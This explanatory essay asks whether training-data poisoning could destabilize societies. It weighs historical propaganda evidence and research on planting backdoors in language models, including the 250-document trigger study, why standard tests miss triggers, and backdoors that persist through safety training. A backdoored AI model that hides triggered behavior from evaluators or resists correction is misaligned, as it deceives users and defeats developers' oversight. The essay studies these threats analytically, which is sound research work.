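# Could Adversaries Poison Chatbot Training to Cause Mass Psychological Destabilization?

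## The scenario and the terms it needs

Data poisoning means placing material in an AI model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. The earliest attacks listed by NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, targeted software that recognized computer worms in 2006 and spam filters in 2008. Attention has since turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models largely on text from the open web, where anyone can publish.

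That openness raises the fear that a hostile state or group could publish material for developers to collect without knowing its purpose, so that the finished chatbots mislead or disturb large numbers of users. This would be a form of psychological warfare, which is planned communication by a state or armed group to weaken an opponent's judgment, morale or cohesion. The aim would be mass psychological destabilization, a disturbance of belief, trust, morale or mental health wide enough to impair how a society functions.

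The question has become more pressing because so many people use chatbots. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT alone has more than 1 billion weekly users, and describes people using it to help with decisions about jobs, business software and home renovations. OpenAI wrote that page partly to attract advertisers, so the emphasis on decisions is a sales pitch, but the number of users alone makes chatbots an obvious target. Security analysts have also noticed reports of users who became delusional during heavy chatbot use. *Manipulating minds*, a report by Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer for the research organization RAND, asks whether someone could deliberately cause such breakdowns on a large scale.

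### From web page to assistant

An assistant, or chatbot, is a language model that a developer has trained to converse and offered to the public, often with web search. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work of developing and running such a model into six stages: collecting and curating data, pretraining, post-training, building the model into a product, releasing it, and monitoring and updating it. Outsiders can influence most of these stages, but they have far more opportunity at some than at others.

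Data collection gives attackers the widest opening. Developers send out crawlers, which are programs that copy web pages, or use Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies. Anthropic (2026) says that it collected data for its model Claude Opus 5 from March 2024 to July 2026 and that its crawlers may encounter "most forms of publicly available online data". In a post on joint research with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Anthropic notes that the collected text includes personal websites and blogs, so anyone can write something that may end up in a model. Anthropic's description of Claude 4 in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* also lists data from third parties, paid contractors and consenting users, and data that Anthropic generated itself.

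Most of what crawlers collect never reaches a model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents and used rules to remove blocked sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, common spam and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies, near-copies and repeated passages reduced that to 9.7 billion. The team then sorted the remainder by topic and by an automatic quality score and sampled from it, so a document could pass every filter and not be used. Across all sources, including academic papers and computer code, 3.87 billion of the 9.97 billion documents in the pool contributed text to the training mix.

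Fewer than 4 in 100 of the original web documents passed the filters. Any particular text had a better chance than that figure suggests, because removing duplicates leaves one copy of each. The filtering rules check length, language, layout and repetition, but not whether a statement is true.

Pretraining comes next and is the largest stage of training. The model adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to get better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the collected text. At this stage, an outsider can reach the model only through the pages that survived. The AI company Reflection reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it started with 245 billion web pages, kept 97 billion after removing exact copies, and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 40 percent of them general web text. A thousand-word article would make up less than one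 ten-billionth of all the training tokens.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. In post-training, developers train the model on example answers and then reward the outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. They select this material far more closely than they select web pages, so less of it comes from strangers. However, NIST warns that developers may gather example answers and ratings from large numbers of people, and Anthropic discloses that its own training mix may include user feedback and bug reports. Post-training still hinders attackers more than it helps them, because it can weaken or overwrite what the model learned from the web. Anthropic lists this among the difficulties that attackers face.

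The developer then builds the model into a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. Web access allows retrieval, in which the assistant fetches web pages while it answers. Anyone who controls a fetched page can influence that answer without changing the model. If the company lets people download the model, an outsider can also retrain a copy, but the altered copy affects only the people who use it. After release, developers often keep adjusting the model on newer data, and each round gives planted text another chance to enter the training data.

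Reflection and the Allen Institute disclose an unusual amount about how they develop their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes public knowledge of how most advanced models are developed as limited. Attackers and independent researchers therefore have little way of knowing which pages a given commercial assistant learned from.

### Four ways to get the same false answer

NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data. The important distinction is whether the poisoning uses a trigger. A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Researchers have planted simple backdoors with surprisingly few documents, 250 in Anthropic's joint study. Poisoning without a trigger aims to change a model's answers for every user who raises a subject, which is closer to what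 a mass destabilization campaign would need.

Suppose an assistant tells a resident that the city's tap water is unsafe when it is safe. One possible cause is poisoning, which would mean that someone planted the claim in pages that the developer later used to train the model. The falsehood is then part of every copy of the model, and removing it may require the developer to retrain.

The false claim may instead come from a web page that the assistant has just fetched. NIST treats control of such pages as a separate capability from control of training data. In this case the model itself hasn't been poisoned, and the false answer disappears once the search tool stops returning the page. A page can also affect answers on the day a search engine finds it, whereas planted training text has no effect until the next model is trained and released. The web pages used to train Olmo 3, for example,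 ended on December 31, 2024, about a year before the team's report came out. An attacker who wanted to use training data to cause alarm during a particular crisis would have to guess its date and subject well in advance.

An insider, such as an employee or the supplier of a ready-made model, could also have altered the model's parameters directly, which NIST calls model poisoning. The attacker needs access to the model or an employee's cooperation, but doesn't have to publish anything on the web.

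The last possibility is that there was no attack. Language models sometimes produce false statements, an error called hallucination, and they also repeat honest mistakes in their training data. The resident sees the same sentence about the water in every case, so a single bad answer is very weak evidence of poisoning, and anyone who claims to have found an attack has to rule out ordinary error first.

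### Four kinds of destabilization

"Mass psychological destabilization" covers several kinds of harm that affect the same people but are otherwise largely unrelated, so evidence that a chatbot can cause one is not evidence that it can cause the others.

The mildest effect is false belief. For example, a man asks an assistant who was responsible for last winter's power cuts, gets a wrong answer and repeats it at work. Researchers can study this with experiments that measure what people believe before a conversation, just after it and some weeks later. But people in every society hold many false beliefs and their societies still function, so a change of opinion in an experiment is much less serious than destabilization.

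People can lose trust in every source without believing any particular falsehood. A mother might get one account of a vaccine from her chatbot, another from the newspaper and a third from her doctor, and decide that she can't rely on any of them. An experiment lasting an afternoon would miss this. Measuring it requires surveys that follow the same people over months or years, and a way to separate the chatbot's contribution from people's other reasons for distrust.

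Panic and demoralization show up in what people do. Customers hear that their bank is about to fail and line up to withdraw their savings. More slowly, a conscript's family decides that the war is lost and urges him to stay home. The relevant records are withdrawals, purchases, absences and desertions. Mass destabilization depends largely on many people acting at once, so evidence about individuals who chat alone, at different times and about different things, does not settle whether a poisoned chatbot could cause it.

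Clinical breakdown is the rarest and most severe form of destabilization. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of new psychosis that arose alongside chatbot use. According to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, the patient had no history of psychosis and had asked ChatGPT about a digital version of her brother. She was also short of sleep and taking prescribed stimulants, so it is hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed. To show that chatbots cause such episodes across a population, researchers would need a large number of diagnoses and a comparison with the rate at which people develop psychosis anyway.

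### The chain of conditions

For a poisoning operation to destabilize a society, all of the following would have to happen:

1. The planted text enters the data that a developer collects.
2. It survives filtering.
3. It changes the model's behavior during pretraining.
4. The change survives post-training.
5. The changed behavior appears in ordinary conversations.
6. Those conversations change what users believe or how they feel.
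7. This happens to enough people to disturb a society.
8. It goes unnoticed for long enough to matter.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, reason in this way about how planted text gets into a training set. They estimate the chance of each step, given that the steps before it have succeeded, and multiply. Extended to the whole operation, the calculation is

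P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈

where each p is the chance that a condition holds once the earlier ones do. Nobody has good values for all eight, but invented ones show how the arithmetic behaves. If every condition had an 80 percent chance, the operation would succeed about 17 percent of the time. If seven had a 95 percent chance and the remaining one had a 1 percent chance, the total would be 0.7 percent. One weak link limits the whole, however strong the others are, and so a striking result about a single link can't establish the danger of the entire operation.

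The formula simplifies in at least two ways. First, an attacker can try repeatedly. Publishing more text raises the odds that some of it enters the data, but not the odds that a reader believes the resulting answer. Second, several of the conditions are matters of degree, and for these the useful quantity is the number of people who meet them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1 percent of a billion users raise the poisoned subject, 5 percent of those get an altered answer, and 10 percent of those change their minds. That leaves 50,000 people, scattered across the world. Whether that is many depends on the harm. It would be a public health disaster if they all developed psychosis, but would hardly be noticed if they only came away with a wrong idea about power cuts.

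Two of these conditions conflict, because an attack that reaches more people is more likely to be noticed. A backdoor can stay hidden for a long time because almost nobody types its trigger, but that also means it rarely affects ordinary conversations. Poisoning that needs no trigger could reach everyone who asks about a subject, but journalists, researchers and the developer's own staff could ask too and see the same answer.

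## What past psychological warfare did to whole populations

The last links in the chain, from a message to a changed mind and from changed minds to a disturbed society, are much older than chatbots. In the twentieth century, governments tried to unsettle enemy populations, and sometimes their own, with radio, leaflets, planted newspaper stories and secret police. Researchers have since measured the effects of some of these campaigns. Their main difficulty is working out how much the propaganda added, because governments usually also bomb, arm militias or arrest people.

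### Radio and ethnic hatred

Hard-liners from Rwanda's Hutu majority founded Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which began broadcasting in July 1993. In April 1994 their allies seized the government and led a genocide against the Tutsi minority. Soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed at least 500,000 people in a little over three months. RTLM's broadcasters called Tutsis cockroaches, urged their extermination and sometimes named individuals, whom listeners then attacked.

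Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills to estimate how much of the violence the station caused. RTLM had only two transmitters, and a hill in the wrong place could leave one village without a signal while the next village heard the station clearly. He used a terrain model to predict how much of each of 1,065 villages could receive RTLM, and compared this with the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted for violence there. Since RTLM's founders probably put the transmitters where they expected support, he compared villages only with others in the same commune, a larger administrative unit, and adjusted for altitude and for distance from the transmitter. In simplified form, his equation is

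log(prosecutions) = β × reception + commune effect + adjustments

where reception runs from 0, if no part of the village gets a signal, to 1, if all of it does. The estimate of β was about 0.5. Because the equation uses logarithms, full reception multiplied prosecutions by about e^0.5, or 1.65.

Few villages had close to full reception, so the effect on the country as a whole was smaller. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants to the station, or 10 percent of everyone prosecuted. As a check, he ran the same analysis on Radio Rwanda, the less extreme state station, and found that better reception made no difference.

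The station accounted for an estimated 29 percent of participation in militia violence, but only 6.5 percent of participation by people outside the militias. Most of the militia effect came from reception in neighboring villages, up to 10 kilometers away, so the broadcasts could lead to violence even in a village where nobody could hear them. The violence may have spread this way because, by perpetrators' own accounts, young militia members drove in from the surrounding area, led the larger attacks and pressured local men to join.

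Some of what listeners learned from RTLM was true. The broadcasts made clear that the new government would not punish people who killed Tutsis or took their property, and that it would treat Hutus who refused to take part as accomplices of the enemy. Militias and soldiers did kill thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. Some of the station's effect may have come from accurate news about what the government would do, which a liar without government backing could not have provided.

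Other researchers think the station mattered less, or that nobody can measure its effect. Straus's *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* draws on a survey of 210 convicted perpetrators, sampled at random in 15 prisons in 2002. When asked whether radio had led them to take part, 85 percent of those who answered said no. None named it as the main reason. Most said that someone had recruited them in person, usually an official, a local notable or a group of violent men. Prisoners may lie about their motives, but few of them blamed the radio, even though it would have been a convenient excuse.

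Straus also points out that most of the killing took place by early May, while the most virulent recorded broadcasts date from mid-May onward. This is weaker evidence because the worst broadcasts may be missing from the record. Of the 34 broadcasts that the international tribunal for Rwanda transcribed, only four are known to come from the weeks of heaviest killing.

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that a village's radio reception is a poor guide to what its people heard. Studies of Zambia and Kenya describe men carrying radios to the fields and neighbors listening together, and one Rwandan militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on a shop roof, then told people what he had heard. Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organization, also tested whether reception helped to predict violence. Yanagizawa-Drott's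 full model identified which of two randomly chosen villages had more prosecutions 64.4 percent of the time. With radio reception removed from the model, the figure was 64.5 percent.

That result is less damaging than it sounds, because by Yanagizawa-Drott's own figures a typical difference in reception changed participation by only 12 or 13 percent, and other differences between villages could easily hide an effect of that size. Danning reports a more awkward finding from the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm, who analyzed communes instead of villages and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and the level of killing.

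The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. If the 10 percent estimate is right, other causes account for 90 percent of participation, and Straus accepts that radio had a "marginal but real impact". He repeats in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019) that it emboldened hard-liners and reinforced in-person recruitment. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* notes that an average effect cannot disprove Straus's main argument that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence.

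None of the four kinds of destabilization quite describes what happened. RTLM spread false beliefs, such as that Tutsi civilians in general were plotting against Hutus. But Yanagizawa-Drott measured participation in organized killing, which is much worse than a false belief and does not require panic.

A radio station can also stir up hatred in people it was never meant for. Serbia and Croatia fought a war from 1991 to 1995, and years later Serbian public radio still carried nationalist programs for listeners in Serbia. Some Croatian villages near the border could receive these programs, and Croats understand the language. For *Cross-border Media and Nationalism*, DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2012) tested reception with an ordinary radio in 139 Croatian villages near the border and found a signal in 16. In the 2007 election, extreme Croatian nationalist parties, which typically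 won about 7 percent of the vote, did 2.3 percentage points better in villages with a signal. Graffiti insulting Serbs was also about twice as common in those villages.

The sample is small, but the researchers also ran an experiment in which they played radio recordings to 80 Croatian students. The students became more hostile to Serbs after hearing Serbian public radio than after hearing only Croatian stations. A more neutral Serbian station had a weaker effect, and none of the recordings changed the students' views of Bosnians or Hungarians. The published version, *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (2014), reports the same pattern in votes, graffiti and the experiment.

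DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that Serbian public radio changed the votes of 3 to 4 percent of the people exposed to it. Its nationalism made Croats more anti-Serbian. This shift in attitude did not depend on a false belief, because Croats who concluded that the radio was hostile to them were right.

### Leaflets, bombs and morale

Military writers often cite the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition dropped about 29 million leaflets on Iraqi troops in Kuwait and southern Iraq, and more than 40 percent of them urged soldiers to surrender or explained how to do it safely. The coalition also ran a radio station, the "Voice of the Gulf", disguised as a local Arab one. The Iraqi army then collapsed. *PSYOP in Desert Shield Storm and Urban Freedom*, an account written to help soldiers plan later operations, credits the messages with persuading about 44 percent of the Iraqi army to desert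 and more than 87,000 men to surrender.

Prisoners' accounts give this some support. *Psychological Effects of U.S. Air Operations in Four Wars, 1941-1991* (Hosmer, 1996) cites a survey of about 250 Iraqi prisoners, of whom 98 percent had seen the leaflets and 88 percent had believed them. Hosmer cautions that most of the men probably came from front-line infantry divisions, where the coalition dropped the most leaflets, so they did not represent the whole army. The survey also left out anyone who read a leaflet and kept fighting until he escaped or died.

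The larger problem is that the Iraqi soldiers had been under air attack for 38 days when the ground offensive began. Many were short of food, and they could see that their own side could not counter the bombing. The leaflets were believable largely because the coalition carried out the attacks they announced. It warned six infantry divisions of a raid by B-52 heavy bombers, carried it out the next day, and then dropped more leaflets pointing out that it had kept its word. When it broadcast a radio frequency for Iraqi commanders who wanted to surrender, without a similar demonstration, it got only a few "nibbles".

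Vietnam is the best comparison. The United States and its allies dropped an estimated 50 billion leaflets there, more than 1,700 times as many as in the Gulf, with similar promises of good treatment. Few troops from the main communist units surrendered or defected. They generally had enough food, chose when to fight and could disappear into the forest afterward. In Korea, North Korean and Chinese units collapsed under sustained attack in 1950 and 1951, but surrenders almost stopped once the survivors had deep bunkers and regular meals.

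Hosmer concludes that military operations produce the most important psychological effects, while messages reinforce and exploit them. He wrote for the US Air Force, which had an interest in hearing that air attacks matter, but the comparison with Vietnam is hard to explain any other way. The Gulf War is the clearest case here of large-scale demoralization. The leaflets' contribution is unknown because the Iraqis who received the most were also under attack.

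Bombing cities tests whether fear and hardship can break a whole civilian population. After the Second World War, the US Strategic Bombing Survey interviewed German and Japanese civilians about how the raids had affected them. Its report *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947) drew on more than 3,700 interviews, along with captured mail and official records, and found widespread fear, fatigue and defeatism. But heavier bombing did not lower morale in proportion, and people in the worst-hit towns were little more demoralized than those in moderately damaged towns.

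More importantly, low morale did not lead to revolt. The survey found that Germans lost confidence in victory and in their leaders but kept working as long as they had the means, partly because they lived in a police state. Hosmer likewise notes that bombing did not keep German workers away from industry. In Japan, 64 percent of those interviewed said that before the surrender they had reached a point where they felt unable to go on with the war, and most of these blamed the air raids. They too kept going until their government surrendered.

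In these interviews, representatives of the winning side asked defeated people to remember how they had felt months earlier, and some may have exaggerated their despair or their distance from the old regime. People's behavior is easier to establish than their feelings. Millions lost their homes or relatives and still turned up for work, so demoralization can be severe and widespread without stopping a society from functioning.

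### The Soviet story about AIDS

Planting text for others to repeat is closer to data poisoning than dropping leaflets is. The best-known example began in July 1983, when *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet newspaper in India, printed an anonymous letter claiming that the US military had created the AIDS virus. *Soviet Bloc Intelligence and Its AIDS Disinformation Campaign* (Boghardt, 2009) traces how the claim spread. A Soviet weekly repeated it in October 1985 and cited *Patriot*, so the story seemed to come from abroad. The next year, an East German biophysicist, Jakob Segal, presented it as a scientific theory. By 1987, the claim had appeared in more than 80 countries and 30 languages.

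The campaign needed patience more than money. Little happened for two years after the letter in *Patriot*. The story spread only when the epidemic had become frightening and Soviet outlets took it up again. Editors who reprinted it often did not know where it had started, which helped the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service.

Surveys found that many Americans came to hold similar beliefs. Boghardt cites one from 1992 in which 15 percent thought it definitely or probably true that someone had deliberately created the virus in a government laboratory. Laura Bogart and Sheryl Thorburn surveyed 500 Black Americans by telephone for *Are HIV/AIDS Conspiracy Beliefs a Barrier to HIV Prevention Among African Americans?* (2005). Nearly half thought HIV was man-made, more than a quarter thought it came from a government laboratory, and 12 percent thought the CIA had created and spread it.

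These figures measure belief in the story, not the effect of the campaign. Neither survey compared people who had come across the Soviet version with people who had not. Many people could have believed the AIDS story without the KGB's campaign. Some Americans had speculated about a laboratory origin on their own, and Black Americans had reason to be suspicious because the US Public Health Service had studied hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, from 1932 to 1972 and left them untreated.

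The outcome was false belief and some distrust of the government and medicine. It may also have harmed people's health. Bogart and Thorburn found that Black men who believed more strongly in HIV conspiracies used condoms less consistently, although the survey could not show that the belief was the cause. There was no panic, and the United States did not become noticeably less stable.

### The Stasi's attacks on individual minds

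The East German secret police, the Stasi, tried more directly than any of these propagandists to make people doubt themselves. It called the method *Zersetzung*, meaning decomposition or corrosion. A January 1976 directive told officers how to use it against dissidents whom the state preferred not to put on trial. Officers were to mix true and false information to ruin a person's reputation, arrange failures at work and in private life to destroy self-confidence, and make members of a group suspect each other.

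This required detailed knowledge of each person. Officers read the target's mail, questioned informants about the target's friendships, ambitions and weaknesses, and then drew up an individual plan, since a rumor of an affair might wreck one marriage but not another. Some measures were petty, such as entering an apartment and moving things around, but they were cruel partly because anyone who complained about them sounded mentally ill. In *Zersetzen*, Sandra Pingel-Schliemann (2002) reconstructed cases from the files and from interviews with victims.

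*Zersetzung* is the clearest documented attempt to destabilize minds, and of the four kinds of harm, its effects came closest to clinical breakdown. Former targets describe lasting anxiety, depression and an inability to trust people. But nobody has reliably counted how many became mentally ill because of it. Those who speak publicly may have suffered more than others, and some targets never learned what the Stasi had done to them.

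*Zersetzung* took a great deal of labor. Informants had to be close enough to a target to learn what would hurt, and officers had to check the results and adjust. In 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff and, on the usual estimates, 170,000 to 190,000 informants, in a country of about 16 million people. They had many other duties, but *Zersetzung* depended on that whole apparatus. Even with these resources, the Stasi used the method only on selected people.

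The presence of informants did affect the population. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compared neighboring East German counties on either side of Stasi district borders, because some district offices recruited more informants than others. Even after reunification, people in counties that had had more informants trusted others less and were less likely to vote. This is good evidence that a state can damage trust across a society. However, the cause was widespread spying, of which *Zersetzung* was only a part, and East Germans were right to suspect that someone they knew was an informant.

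### The panic of 1938

People who argue that a single false message could panic a country are likely to mention *The War of the Worlds*. On October 30, 1938, the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's radio play about a Martian invasion, partly in the form of news bulletins. The next day's newspapers reported terror across the country. People have long treated the broadcast as evidence of what psychological warfare might do, although Welles was trying to entertain his listeners.

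The standard figures come from *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), by the psychologist Hadley Cantril. He estimated that about 6 million people heard the play, that 28 percent of them took it for news, and that 70 percent of those, or about 1.2 million people, were frightened or disturbed. But the poll behind these numbers took place weeks after the broadcast, following heavy press coverage, when people may have misremembered whether they had listened. "Disturbed" could also mean much less than panic. Cantril's team interviewed 135 people in detail and chose most of them because the broadcast had upset them.

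Later researchers found much less panic. Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow (2013), in *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic*, cite a telephone ratings survey of 5,000 households that night, in which only 2 percent were listening to the play. They argue that newspapers, which had lost advertising to radio, were glad to portray it as irresponsible. A. Brad Schwartz (2015), in *Broadcast Hysteria*, read nearly 2,000 letters that listeners sent to Welles and the government. Some described terror, and a few people fled, but most of the writers had not been frightened.

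The 1938 War of the Worlds broadcast caused a brief false belief in a minority of its audience and panic in a small part of that minority. Many worried listeners learned the truth by turning to another station, looking out of the window or telephoning someone. A version broadcast in Quito, Ecuador, in 1949 did more harm. When frightened residents learned that it was fiction, a crowd burned down the station's building and several people died. The false belief had lasted less than an evening, and the crowd attacked the people who had caused it.

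### What the large effects had in common

The two largest effects were the mass killing in Rwanda and the collapse of the Iraqi army, and in both cases an armed organization backed the message. A Rwandan who believed the radio station RTLM could join a militia already active nearby. An Iraqi soldier who believed a leaflet could surrender to an army that would feed him, and if he stayed he could expect another raid. Someone who poisoned a chatbot might reach more people than RTLM did, but would still need such an organization or some other way to get people to act on what they believed. The evidence for this need comes mostly from Hosmer's comparison of five periods of fighting in three wars, which also differed in terrain, food and much else.

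Existing hostility also seems to matter. Rwanda had been in a civil war since 1990, and Croats near the border remembered a Serbian occupation. The strongest evidence comes from Nazi Germany. Maja Adena and colleagues (2015), cited by Danning, found that antisemitic radio led to more denunciations of Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism but fewer where antisemitism had been weak. But more hostility does not always mean a larger effect. In Croatia, the radio had less influence in villages that had suffered more in the war. DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that memories of the fighting had already made people there as nationalistic as the broadcasts could have made them.

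It is unclear whether a campaign needs to control the main source of news. Radio was the only news source for most Rwandans, and RTLM had about half as much effect where primary education was higher by 6 percentage points. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that people who could read had access to more moderate newspapers, but educated villages may have differed in other ways. Serbian radio changed some votes in Croatia even though every villager surveyed could also receive Croatian radio. A dominant channel may be necessary for a large effect but not for a small one, though two cases are too few to be sure.

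This evidence comes from a handful of campaigns, most of which became famous because something terrible happened. Failed campaigns left less to study, so the evidence probably makes propaganda look more powerful than it usually is. But it could also understate propaganda's effect. Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages within Rwanda, and such a comparison cannot detect an effect on the whole country at once. If RTLM helped the hard-liners defeat their moderate rivals in the capital, as Straus thinks it did, then it contributed to killings even in villages its signal didn't reach, and the estimate of 10 percent is too low.

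## Hidden triggers planted in training data

Someone who poisons training data can reach people only by first changing a model, whereas propagandists of the last century mostly put their messages directly in front of people. The best evidence that an outsider could change a model comes from experiments with backdoors, which need a trigger to activate them.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

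An attacker can create a backdoor by planting documents in the pretraining data in which one kind of text reliably follows a rare phrase. The model learns to continue the phrase that way. When the phrase is absent, the model behaves as it would have anyway, because it learned almost nothing about ordinary questions from the planted documents.

Developers usually check a new model by giving it a large set of test questions. Suppose that the trigger appears in a fraction q of everything people type. The chance that n test questions all lack it is

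P(missed) = (1 − q)ⁿ

If each test question has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a backdoor's trigger, a developer who asks 10,000 questions has a 99 percent chance of missing the backdoor. If the trigger is a string of characters that nobody would type by accident, the chance per question is practically zero, and asking more questions of the same kind doesn't help. Developers can search for backdoors in other ways, but good scores on an ordinary test are almost no evidence that a model has no backdoor.

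Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* using Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The original model and a copy with a backdoor scored within one percentage point of each other on each of eight standard tests. Phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor at first, but rarely did after further training on clean text, so a tester who happened to try a similar phrase would probably have seen nothing unusual.

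### The experiment with 250 documents

The same paper fully describes Anthropic's joint 250-document study. The team wanted to know whether larger models are harder to poison. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model learned from 260 billion tokens. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double the amount of text per parameter. For each combination of model size and amount of text, they trained three models with each of 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, for a total of 72 models.

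The model was supposed to produce random gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it. Anthropic says the team chose this behavior partly because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning each model into an assistant.

They measured it with perplexity, which expresses how hard a text is to predict. If a model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

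perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text has a perplexity of 20. Fluent text has a low perplexity, and random text has a very high one. The team had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text had noticeably broken down at that level.

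With 250 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded at every model size. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in all the models. In Anthropic's charts, the rise was about 240 for the smallest model and above 400 for the largest. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size, which the charts help explain. The backdoor began to work in the two largest models only after they had trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest model needed somewhat more.

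### Why the number matters more than the percentage

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's, yet the attack worked about as well on both. Success depended on how many poisoned documents a model had been trained on, and the amount of clean text made little difference.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. With documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, that share would be about 7,000 documents for their smallest model, 155,000 for their largest, and 14 million for Reflection's Beam model, which was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. On that assumption, large models are safe because they learn from so much text. If a fixed number of documents is enough, they lose this protection,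 and training on more web pages also gives attackers more places to publish.

The team found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made Pythia switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. They also retrained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the service OpenAI offers its customers, on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the language switch worked more than 80 percent of the time once the data included 50 to 90 poisoned examples. A curve fitted to these results suggests that the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the size of the dataset, but only about as fast as the logarithm of its logarithm, so it barely increases. The team caution that other curves would fit the same points.

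Adding clean data doesn't always weaken a poisoning attack and can even strengthen it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) retrained an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a particular name appeared. With those examples alone, it never did. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German to 72 percent of the prompts that contained the name and to none of the others. The attack still failed below a minimum number of poisoned examples. The experiment retrained a finished model on a narrow task, and it's unclear whether anything similar happens in pretraining, where the clean data is the whole web.

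The figure of 250 counts only documents that reached the model, and most web pages don't. Anthropic notes that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting any page into the training data, and that knowing the required number does not solve that problem.

It also applies to a narrow behavior tied to a trigger. Making a model worse for everyone is a different task, and researchers measure it against the poisoned share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with varying amounts of corrupted text and recorded how much harder they then found it to predict clean text. The damage Δ roughly followed

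Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. They prove that in a wide class of smooth models a equals 2, so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. A model trained on clean data is already at the point of lowest error, like a ball at the bottom of a bowl, and a small push barely raises it. Their real models did not follow the rule exactly, and the values of a were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues also used larger shares than backdoor researchers do, and they did not test whether a fixed number of documents would have done as well. Still, nothing in their results suggests that a few hundred documents could noticeably spoil a large model for its ordinary users.

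### Whether a backdoor survives further training

Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor in models that had only been pretrained, and their paper does not show that the backdoor would survive post-training.

The German backdoor gradually worked less often as the team continued training Pythia on clean text. The speed of the decline varied with how the poisoned examples had been spread through training, in ways the team could not explain. The team then imitated post-training by training the model on examples of German questions answered in English, and the backdoor almost disappeared. In the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 percent.

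This test probably overstates how well post-training works against backdoors. The team knew the planted behavior was a switch to German and trained the model on examples that directly countered it. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose examples that way, although ordinary safety training would cover some obvious kinds of harm. In earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues in 2024, a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish survived post-training, but one that made it comply with harmful requests mostly did not.

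Much of the concern about lasting backdoors comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into a version of Anthropic's Claude. Standard safety training failed to remove them, especially from larger models. Because the researchers had full control of the model, the work showed that a backdoor could persist, but not that an outsider could plant one.

Later attempts to repeat the result have produced less clear findings. The Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication with Meta's Llama models at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Further training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoor from some models but not others, depending on details such as the algorithm used to adjust the weights. Training the 70-billion-parameter models to talk like pirates stopped the backdoor in every case, but it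 came back when the team trained them to talk normally again. One of the small models kept its backdoor through every method the team tried, the opposite of what *Sleeper Agents* would suggest. The team used at least 100,000 training examples for each model and concluded that lasting backdoors may be harder to create than the original paper implied.

### Larger models and more complex behavior

Gibberish is about the simplest behavior an attacker could plant, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. Souly and colleagues say they don't know whether more complex behaviors need more documents, and Anthropic says it doesn't know whether larger models do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

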